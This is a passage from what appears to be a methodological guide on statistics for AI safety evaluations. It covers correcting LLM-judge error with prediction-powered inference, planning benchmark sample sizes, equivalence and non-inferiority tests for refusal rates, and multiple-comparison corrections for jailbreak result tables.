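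The same paper recommends reporting the difference between models in J (TPR − FPR), a summary of judge quality, and treats a large difference as a warning sign. But a small difference does not justify using the same error rates for both models. In the example, J is 0.60 for both systems, yet the pooled correction fails badly. A paper should therefore also report the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends too.

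### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average directly without estimating the two error rates. It combines many cheap verdicts from a judge with a small number of human labels:

1. The judge scores every response.
2. The team draws a random subset, and people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts.
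3. For each response in the subset, the team subtracts the judge's score from the human label. The average of these differences estimates the correction.
4. The team adds this correction to the judge's average on the remaining responses.
5. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the judge's average and the correction.

Suppose the fictional team tests one defence on 1,100 prompts and labels 100 random responses by hand. The judge flags 270 of the other 1,000, or 27%. The labelled responses divide as follows.

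| | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 18 | 12 |
| Judge: harmless | 2 | 68 |

The judge flags 30% of this subset, but people find only 20% harmful, so the correction is −10 points and the corrected rate is 27 − 10 = 17%. If H is the human label, J the judge's score, n the number of labelled responses and N the number of the others, the standard error is

√(Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n).

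The standard error here is √(0.197/1,000 + 0.13/100), or 3.9 percentage points. Most of it comes from having only 100 human labels, so scoring more responses with the judge would reduce it only slightly.

A newer version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. The estimate is the human rate plus λ times the difference between the judge's rates on the unlabelled and labelled responses. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and λ = 0 gives the human rate alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.52, which gives 20 + 0.52 × (27 − 30) = 18.4%.

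| Method | Estimated ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,100 responses | 27.3% | 24.6% to 29.9% |
| Human labels alone, 100 responses | 20.0% | 12.2% to 27.8% |
| Simple correction | 17.0% | 9.4% to 24.6% |
| Weighted correction | 18.4% | 12.3% to 24.6% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it leaves out the judge's bias. The weighted correction is about as precise as 164 human labels would be. Arawjo gives the formula for this effective number of labels:

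n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)),

where M is the total number of responses and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.43. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the labels worth roughly 1.5 times as many when the judge scores a large dataset. Below about 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using.

To compare two defences on the same prompts, people should label both responses to each prompt in the subset. The team then applies the same steps to the gap between the defences on each prompt, so the correction accounts for any difference in how the judge treats the two defences.

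The correction removes false certainty, but the result may be imprecise. Suppose a team adds 100 hand-labelled responses for each of the two systems with expected rates of 46% and 60%. The simple correction would reduce the expected gap from 14 points to zero, with a 95% interval of about 14 points on either side. The team would often miss a real difference of 10 points, and would need more human labels to detect it reliably.

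### Significance tests on judge scores

Arawjo simulated running ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores. His scenarios had no true difference between the groups but varied the judge's bias and random error, the sample size, the number of human labels and the type of score. He ran each of nine tests on 2,046 scenarios, with 200 simulated datasets per scenario. The ordinary tests often produced far too many false positives, while versions corrected with PPI kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

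Researchers often justify using raw scores by reporting high agreement between the judge and people. Arawjo found that high agreement can be misleading. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false-positive risk under several common agreement measures was highest at values of about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect agreement. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. For continuous scores, the risk rose as the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores increased.

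A likely explanation is that agreement measures respond strongly to random error, while false positives come from bias that differs between groups. A judge that adds 0.15 points to every response from one model can still rank responses almost as people do. If the judge also makes little random error, the test can more easily detect this small bias and will report it as a difference between the models.

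Pass-or-fail scores, such as those used to calculate an ASR, are an exception to this pattern. For these scores, a higher Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, did reduce the risk. But it did not make raw scores safe. In one setting with a biased judge, the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These percentages depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they are not estimates of how many published findings are false.

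In one of his examples, he had six language models from different providers score 860 real student essays on four topics. Their average score agreed well with human raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 on the labelled subset. In a test on the models' raw scores, the difference between topics was highly significant (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. But trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

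With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random subsets of labelled essays, and the corrected test was significant in 5% of them. The story around the data is fictional and the essays don't involve harmful requests, but the same error could arise in a safety comparison if a judge reacts to one model's writing style.

Judge bias can also hide a real improvement. In another example, based on synthetic data, a judge that favoured long answers found no difference between two versions of a system, although the version with shorter answers was better. The corrected analysis found the improvement.

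### The judge-corrected Wilcoxon test

Standard PPI applies to averages of scores for individual items. It does not fit ranks, because an item's rank depends on all the other items. For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, Arawjo therefore uses the averages of pairs of differences, which also underlie the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. He corrects a quantity based on these averages for judge error and tests that quantity instead of the rank sum itself.

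The corrected Wilcoxon test kept a false-positive rate close to 5% in the simulations, but it applies only to graded scores. For pass-or-fail data, Arawjo validated corrected t-tests, and evalstats uses a corrected paired t-test where it would otherwise use McNemar's mid-p test. The corrected Wilcoxon test still does not compare means, so a team interested in average harmfulness should use the corrected paired t-test for graded scores too.

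### How many labels, and which ones

evalstats reports no judge-corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 per method. The minimum is partly a practical choice, informed by his simulations and by earlier evidence that PPI can perform poorly with very few labels. The package's main comparison function also requires at least 50 judged items and cannot yet combine the correction with repeated runs.

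The labelled responses must be a random sample. If the team labels only the responses that the judge flagged, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, the correction can't account for successes that the judge missed. The team also has to keep these labels separate from any data it used to improve the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge will make fewer errors on the labelled responses than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. PPI also assumes that the human labels are correct, so a vague definition of harm or careless labelling will bias the corrected result.

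Correcting a very low success rate takes far more than 30 labels. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 labelled responses, PPI treats it as perfect, but by the rule of three it could still be wrong on up to about 10% of responses, which is much higher than the ASR of a strong defence. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items for each method, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing this in the paper. This keeps PPI from treating the judge as perfect, but it cannot replace real labels.

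When the judge flags only a few responses, a team can have people read all of them and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 responses, and people confirm 12. If they also read 300 of the other 980 and find no missed successes, the estimated ASR is 1.2%. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses could still be missed successes, so the true rate could be nearly twice as high. This design needs a separate weighted analysis, because basic PPI assumes that every response was equally likely to get a human label.

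## Choosing the number of prompts and reading a non-significant result

Before running an evaluation, a team can calculate how many prompts it needs to detect a given gap, or which gaps a benchmark of fixed size can detect. It also needs a way to interpret a non-significant result, because the two defences may be equally safe or the benchmark may be too small to detect a difference between them.

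### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the true gap between two methods and σ_D² the variance of the difference between their scores on one prompt. With N shared prompts, the standard error of the observed gap is σ_D/√N. A test at the 0.05 level finds a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. For a power of 80%, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

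δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / √N.

This is the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true gap that the test will find at the chosen power. Solving for N gives the number of prompts:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_D² / δ².

Miller and Kotawala both give this formula. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

For pass-or-fail scores, σ_D² equals d − δ², where d is the share of discordant prompts. Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 15%. It expects 15% of prompts to be discordant, with 10% succeeding only against the old defence and 5% only against the new one. The variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so

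N = 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025 ≈ 463 prompts.

In an unpaired comparison, the variance is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875, so each method needs about 900 prompts. That is 1.95 times as many as in a paired design, close to the median ratio of 2.15 in Kotawala's 40 comparisons of language models. Half of those ratios lay between 1.60 and 2.75. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's planning formula assumes paired data.

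Halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost. Detecting a fall of 2.5 points with the same discordance would take almost 1,900 prompts.

Kotawala checked the paired formula on three real pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, he drew 1,000 samples of the recommended size from the benchmark data and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, as intended.

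The discordant share is the hardest input to guess. Earlier results on the same benchmark are the best guide, and the team should try several values. The example implies a correlation of 0.49 between the two defences' results. The team would need about 550 prompts if the true correlation were 0.39, and about 370 if it were 0.59.

It is also risky to assume that nearly all discordant prompts will favour the better method. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared refusals with and without tools for seven models on three safety benchmarks. Every model refused less often with tools, and all 21 differences were significant, but on 26% to 45% of the discordant prompts, the model refused only with tools.

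A study needs roughly 7.85/r² discordant prompts, where r is the net lead as a share of all discordant prompts. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the HoliSafe benchmark, the split was 228 to 96, so about 47 discordant prompts would have been enough. For Kimi-K2.5 on VLSBench, the split was 236 to 192, and a study planned for a lead of that size would need about 740.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

Many power calculators handle only unpaired data. Multiplying their answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' results, can give far too few prompts for a paired comparison. Kotawala tried this for success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. He reports that Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr each return 736, which becomes 515 after the multiplication. The paired formula gives 1,028. With 515 prompts, the power would be about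 51% instead of 80%.

The figure of 736 includes the sampling variance of only one method, but the sampling variance of both affects the gap. For small gaps, the shortcut therefore gives almost exactly half the correct number. The Python library statsmodels returns 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost right.

A user can check any sample-size calculator by entering 65% and 60%. For two independent groups, it should return about 1,470 prompts per group. A result near 736 means the formula compares one group with a fixed rate. The same program may give either result, depending on which function the user calls. Kotawala shows that this mistake is easy to make but does not claim to have found it in published evaluations.

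### What common benchmarks can resolve

Most safety benchmarks have a fixed size, which limits how small a gap they can detect. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones. *XSTest* (2023) measures needless refusals with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and adds 200 unsafe ones for contrast. HarmBench has 510 requests, but *StructTransform* (2025) uses its standard test subset of 159. AdvBench has 520 requests, but *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) runs most of its experiments on a subset of 50. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 test cases, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026).

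The table shows the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, at 80% power for three shares of discordant prompts. The values come from the approximation 2.8 × √(d/N), which slightly overstates the larger differences.

| Benchmark | Prompts | 5% discordant | 15% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, subset | 50 | None | 15 | 22 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 100 | None | 11 | 15 |
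| HarmBench, standard test subset | 159 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 12 |
| XSTest, safe | 250 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| AdvBench, full | 520 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

With 100 prompts and 15% discordance, an 11-point gap means that about 13 of the 15 discordant prompts favour the same defence. At the same discordance, only the three largest sets in the table can reliably detect a 5-point improvement.

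"None" means that even the largest possible gap would often go undetected, because the gap cannot exceed the share of discordant prompts. If two strong defences are expected to differ on 5% of JailbreakBench prompts and every difference favours the new one, the exact McNemar test will be significant only 38% of the time. The test needs at least six discordant prompts to reach significance, and the expected number is five.

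With 200 prompts, the fictional team could detect a gap of 6.6 points in the overlapping case, where 11% of prompts were discordant, and 10.3 points in the scattered case, where 27% were. The team's observed gap of 7 points lies between the two.

If you can't add prompts to the benchmark, averaging several responses per prompt can help because it reduces σ_D². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures use the variance of 1/9, which appears to be a mistake. With the corrected value of 1/12, they become 12.9 and 6.8 points, and his estimate for detecting a 3-point gap without response noise drops from 969 questions to 727. His advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since pass-or-fail scores usually vary more than the scores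 in that example.

### Planning the number of sources

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If many prompts come from the same template or scenario, the results are less precise, and the team must multiply N by the design effect. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether earlier results can predict this loss of precision before a team runs an evaluation.

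One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems in which each template produces many variants. Over repeated draws, the score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were instead ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so a 10-point difference could easily appear between two equally good models.

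Qiu estimated the correlation between variants on a pilot set derived from 15 original questions and predicted how much the standard deviation would grow on the others. Using the textbook design effect, the predicted ratio was 2.77, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template design used a large share of those available, which made its score vary less. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 splits of the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

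The second test used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for variants of a maths template. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 random tasks. The public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict this reduction for a typical new system, and results from three systems were almost as good.

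At a correlation of 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, so extra variants add little here too. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, none of which appear in the main evaluation. His pilot took more resources than a single evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimate or already has suitable results.

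Qiu studied single-model scores on maths and programming, so a team comparing defences should estimate the correlation of the per-prompt gaps on its own benchmark. The method also worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On the more concentrated designs, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% to 85% of the time. Many attack success rates use this kind of rule, so a small pilot is a less reliable basis for planning those evaluations.

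### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally safe"

Suppose a team tests an attack against an old and a new defence on the same 100 prompts. The attack succeeds against only the old defence on nine prompts and against only the new defence on six. Its success rates differ by 3 percentage points, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.61. This result does not show that the defences are equally safe.

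The 95% Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from −5.0 to 10.8 points, so the new defence could let through anywhere from 5 points more attacks than the old one to almost 11 points fewer. Following the plan above would also have shown the team in advance that, with 100 prompts and 15% discordance, a true 5-point improvement has only about a 25% chance of producing a significant result.

A larger p-value is not stronger evidence of equality either. If a team tested 50 prompts and the discordant ones split three to two, the exact p-value would be 1, but the confidence interval for the difference would be about 20 percentage points wide and would include a serious loss of safety.

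### Power calculated from the observed gap

Calculating the power of a test as if the observed gap were the true one does not help interpret a non-significant result. Some researchers take high "observed power" as evidence that there is no difference, but Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power* that the p-value alone determines observed power.

For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with a normal approximation, the values correspond as follows.

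| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 18% |
| 0.60 | 8% |

A non-significant result in such a test always has an observed power of about 50% or less, so saying that the test "had low observed power" only repeats that p was above 0.05. Of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, so it is stronger evidence *against* equality, although people usually interpret it as stronger evidence for equality.

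A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a true gap larger than the minimum detectable difference. If the 15 discordant prompts had split 11 to 4, the exact test would give p = 0.12, which is not significant. The benchmark could detect a gap of 11 points with 80% power, but the 95% interval would run from −0.9 to 14.7 points, so a true gap of 14 points would be compatible with the data. Once the results are in, the interval should be used instead of the power calculation to judge how large the true gap could be.

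Kotawala puts observed gaps into his sample-size formula to show how large a benchmark must be to detect them. He acknowledges that for a single pair of models this gives no more information than the p-value. The calculation is still a useful warning about repeating a study, because if a result has p = 0.05 and the observed gap is the true one, a new study needs about twice as many prompts to reach 80% power. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) also accepts the objection for a single test, but defends other power calculations based on observed effects.

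### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To show that two methods perform alike, a team has to test the hypothesis that they differ and reject it. In this *equivalence test*, the team first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference it considers unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in either direction. Hoenig and Heisey describe a simple version in which the team can reject this hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The confidence level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

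A *non-inferiority test* has a margin on one side only. It suits a claim that a new method is not much worse than the old one, when it would not matter if the new method were better. The European Medicines Agency recommends that drug trials fix the margin in the protocol and then check that the whole two-sided 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

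Suppose a developer claims that a new defence does not increase its model's refusals of harmless requests. Before the test, the developer decides that an increase of up to 5 percentage points would be acceptable. It then tests the model with each defence on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. The model refuses 20 prompts (8.0%) with the old defence and 23 (9.2%) with the new one. It refuses 11 prompts only with the new defence and 8 only with the old.

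The Bonett–Price 95% interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from −2.4 to 4.8 points. The upper limit is below the chosen margin of 5 points, so the new defence is non-inferior at that margin, though it would not be at a margin of 3 points. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.65, which on its own would not have supported the claim of non-inferiority.

The sample-size formula also works here, with the margin in place of the gap. If the true refusal rate does not change and 7.6% of prompts are discordant, as in the example, the team needs

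7.85 × 0.076 / 0.05² ≈ 240 prompts

for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority. A 2-point margin would take about 1,500 prompts, and with JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests the smallest practical margin is about 8 points. If the new defence truly adds one point of refusals, only 4 points of a 5-point margin remain, and the number rises from 240 to about 370.

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold, the software that wraps a model to make it work as an agent. He registered an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance. A scaffold called ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was significant (p = 0.017) but also equivalent to no change within that margin. Equivalence on average does not show that each model is unaffected. With another scaffold,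 the share of answers that resisted flattering the user fell by 16.8 points for one model and rose by 18.8 points for another.

The margin needs a justification that does not depend on the results. EMA asks for both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no single rule fits every case. For refusals, the team could ask how many extra refusals its users would tolerate. If it chose the margin after seeing an upper limit of 4.8 points, it could pick 5 just so that the result fell within the margin. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026) suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were known. All five intervals fell within it, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and does not claim that 7 points is negligible.

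When nobody has fixed a margin, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests reporting the smallest margin the data would support, so that readers can compare it with their own tolerance. In the refusal example, this margin is 4.8 points, the upper limit of the interval.

Equivalence tests also depend on the right unit of analysis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found two conditions consistent with equivalence within 5 points, using only three averages from repeated runs. The paper acknowledges that these runs differed only through randomness on the server, and that a paired test on the 5,000 items would be stronger and require no new model calls.

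A developer who claims that a defence blocks more attacks without causing more refusals needs to show both a significant reduction in successful attacks on the harmful prompts and non-inferiority in refusals on the harmless ones. The developer should also compare later versions with the same original baseline. If each update were compared only with the previous one, four updates that each added 3 percentage points to the refusal rate could all pass with a 5-point margin, even though the rate had risen by 12 points.

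## Testing many models, attacks or benchmarks at once

A typical table in a jailbreak paper covers ten attacks on five target models. Suppose each of the 50 cells is tested for whether the attack's success rate differs from that of plain requests. If no attack has any effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result, so the table will contain 2.5 false findings on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Tests in one table are usually not independent, because they share prompts and models. The average is still 2.5, but the false findings tend to cluster, so many tables have none and others have several.

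*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found 14 of the 21 pairs significantly different at the 0.05 level. It did not correct for the number of tests because the study was exploratory. If all seven models were equally safe, about one pair would be significant by chance, so most of the 14 differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which. Mistral-7B differs from two of the other models with p below 0.001, and those differences would remain significant even after a strict correction for 21 tests, while a difference with p = 0.03 would not.

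### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the fictional team compares its two defences on six target models and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.026, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.20. Without a correction, five are significant at the 0.05 level.

*Bonferroni's correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With six tests, a p-value must be at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083 to be significant, and only the smallest one meets that threshold. The correction controls the *family-wise error rate*, which is the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. If each of the six tests has a 0.83% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

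*Holm's procedure* controls the same error rate but relaxes the limit after each significant result. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/6, the second with 0.05/5, the third with 0.05/4 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that one and all larger ones as not significant. Here the first two pass and the third, 0.026, fails. To see why the relaxed limits still control the error rate, suppose four of the six null hypotheses are true. The first of these that the procedure tests comes third at the latest, so its limit is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four gives a p-value that small is at most 5%.

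The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of significant results that are false positives. The team sorts the p-values in the same way and gives the one in position i a limit of 0.05 × i/6. It then works down from the largest p-value to the first one within its limit, and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. Here 0.20 and 0.045 fail and 0.030 passes, so 0.026 is also significant, although it is slightly above its own limit.

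| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when every null hypothesis is true and is smaller otherwise. Controlling the false discovery rate therefore allows more findings when some effects are real. This was also the rate that was too high in the earlier example of a laboratory testing 100 changes. The basic procedure for controlling it assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, while Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures work however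 the tests are related.

Holm's procedure detects every difference that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so it is the better default when even one false claim would matter, for example when a developer will act on each result separately. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many attacks, where the team will retest the promising ones. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, considers false discovery rates less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher must decide what rate is acceptable. This objection is weak because the 0.05 level for the family-wise error rate is also a choice.

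Ackerman and colleagues use a variant of Holm's procedure called Holm–Šidák. For six tests, its first threshold is 1 − 0.95^(1/6) = 0.0085 instead of 0.0083, so the gain in power is tiny. They describe the variant as valid for any dependence between tests, but that is guaranteed only for Holm's original procedure.

### Choosing the family of comparisons

A correction depends on the size of the family, which is the set of tests it covers. In a paper introducing one of the ten attacks in the table, the family might be the comparisons between that attack and the other nine on each of the five models, which is 45 tests. In a review that isn't focused on one attack, it might be the comparisons between all pairs of attacks on each model, which is 225 tests. The strictest Holm limit is 0.0011 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second. Demšar advises against testing all pairs when the question is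 only whether a new method beats the existing ones, because the extra tests reduce statistical power.

The family should contain every test that the team would have reported as a finding had it been significant. The team has to choose the family before seeing the results, because it could otherwise remove tests until a result becomes significant. For example, if it reported only the three target models with the smallest p-values, the Holm limits would be 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and the p-value of 0.026 would become significant.

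Ackerman and colleagues' software can test all pairs of systems, the first system against the rest, or each system against the next. They warn that the last two options are valid only if the user ordered the systems without looking at the scores, for example by number of parameters.

A claim needs no correction for multiple testing if it requires every test to be significant. If the team will call defence B better only when it is significantly better on all six models, the team can test each model at the 0.05 level. When the claim is false, B is no better on at least one model. The test on that model has at most a 5% chance of being significant, so the team has at most a 5% chance of making the false claim. The same applies to a developer who must show both fewer successful attacks and no unacceptable rise in refusals.

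Counting the statistically significant results in a table is a poor way to summarize it. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on all of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. The count of significant wins would be zero, even though nobody would attribute 1,000 straight wins to chance.

### Friedman's test for several methods over several datasets

*Friedman's test*, which Demšar recommends for more than two methods, asks whether there is any difference among them at all. The researcher ranks the k methods on each of N datasets, with 1 for the best and shared ranks for ties, and averages the ranks of each method. If the methods are equivalent, every average rank R should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic is

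χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4],

where Σ adds up the k methods. It approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom when there are more than about ten datasets and five methods.

In his example, four versions of a decision-tree program ran on 14 datasets and had average ranks of 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96. The test statistic is 9.28. A less conservative version of the test converts this to an F statistic of 3.69, which is above the critical value of 2.85, so at least some of the versions of the program differ.

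Friedman's test doesn't show which ones. The traditional follow-up, the *Nemenyi test*, declares two methods different if their average ranks differ by at least the *critical difference*,

CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where q is 2.57 for four methods at the 0.05 level. This gives 1.25, more than the largest gap of 1.18, so no pair is significant. If the researcher had planned only to compare the three tuned versions with the original program, a Bonferroni correction for three tests would lower the critical difference to 1.16 and make one of them significant. Holm's procedure makes two significant, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.019 against limits of 0.017 and 0.025.

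The Nemenyi test has the least power when there are many methods and few datasets, which is when safety papers would most often use it. For ten attacks on five target models, the critical difference in average rank is 6.1, and the largest possible difference is 9. An attack that came first on every model would be significantly better only than attacks with an average rank above 7.

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, describe more powerful follow-up tests for comparing all pairs, which use the logical links between the hypotheses. With three methods, if methods 1 and 2 differ, method 3 cannot equal both, so at most one of the three null hypotheses can still be true. After the first significant result, Shaffer's procedure can therefore use a significance threshold of 0.05 where Holm's would use 0.025. With five classifiers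 on 30 datasets, Nemenyi's test found significant differences in 4 of the 10 pairs, Holm's procedure in 5, Shaffer's in 6, and a more complex method in 8.

### The objection to mean ranks

All these follow-ups compare average ranks, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows how this can produce a significant difference between two algorithms that perform equally well overall. Algorithm A scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, and algorithm B does the reverse, so any paired test of the two gives p = 1. When three more algorithms are added to the comparison, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which is above the critical difference of 1.4 and therefore counts as significant.

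The same thing can happen when a paper includes weaker versions of its own method. Suppose a new attack and an established one each win on 10 of 20 benchmarks, and the paper adds four ablated versions of the new attack that always rank just behind it. When the established attack wins, it is one rank ahead of the new attack. When it loses, it also ranks below the four ablated versions, so it is five ranks behind. The new attack's average rank is therefore better by 2, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.7 for six methods.

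Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms that clearly differed on 20 datasets, together with three much better ones. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time and the mean-rank test less than 5% of the time. On real results from 54 datasets, one pair of classifiers differed significantly in only seven of the ten possible groups of four, so the result depended on which other classifiers were included.

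They recommend running a signed-rank test on each pair, or a sign test if the differences are not symmetric, and correcting the p-values for the number of pairs. For that pair of classifiers, the signed-rank test gives p = 0.0002 whatever else is in the table. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate by itself, so it doesn't require a significant Friedman test first. Its significance thresholds still get stricter as methods are added, which is another reason to fix the family of comparisons early. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) also finds that the usual diagrams of average ranks can be manipulated, deliberately or not, and proposes a table of pairwise comparisons instead.

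In *MARS*, Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) object that ranks don't reflect the size of a win. In one invented scenario, method A beats method B by 45 points on 20 datasets and loses by 1 point on 20 others, yet the two have the same average rank. This is a fair criticism of average ranks, but the signed-rank test would give p of about 0.007 or less here, because the large differences get the high ranks. The paper proposes weighting each rank by how far the method's score is from the best and worst scores on that dataset, so the result again depends on which other methods are in the table.

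Comparing ten attacks with pairwise signed-rank tests takes 45 tests, so the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0011 to be significant. The exact test cannot reach that with fewer than 11 datasets, even if one attack beats the other on all of them. A table with five target models is therefore too small, and it is better to average each prompt's results over the models and compare the attacks prompt by prompt. The conclusion then applies to new prompts on these five models, not to other models.

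### Two capability leaderboards reanalysed

Kotawala applied corrections of this kind to two public leaderboards. In the 40 comparisons described earlier, which come from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, he found 11 pairs *unresolved*. On the second version, he compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro and found 4 of the 9 pairs unresolved.

A pair of models is unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than the sample-size formula requires for 80% power, assuming the true gap equals the observed one. This is equivalent to a gap of less than 2.8 standard errors, or a p-value above about 0.005. An unresolved pair can therefore still differ significantly. For example, the models in eighth and ninth place on MMLU-Pro differ with p = 0.008, but they are unresolved because the formula requires 13,086 questions and the benchmark has 12,032.

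On the first leaderboard, the result depended mostly on the size of the gap.

| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved | Unresolved after correction for 40 tests | Median size needed, as a multiple of the actual size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
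| All | 40 | 11 | 14 | 0.16 |

The correction multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11. Kotawala uses the Bonferroni limit for every pair, so the count of 14 could be slightly too high for Holm's procedure. The uncorrected count ranges from 9 to 12 when the estimated correlation between models varies by 0.1 in either direction.

He applied each of the following adjustments separately.

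| Adjustment | Open LLM Leaderboard v1 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 14 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Continuous monitoring | 14 of 40 | 5 of 9 |
| Clustering by subject | not calculated | 6 of 9 |

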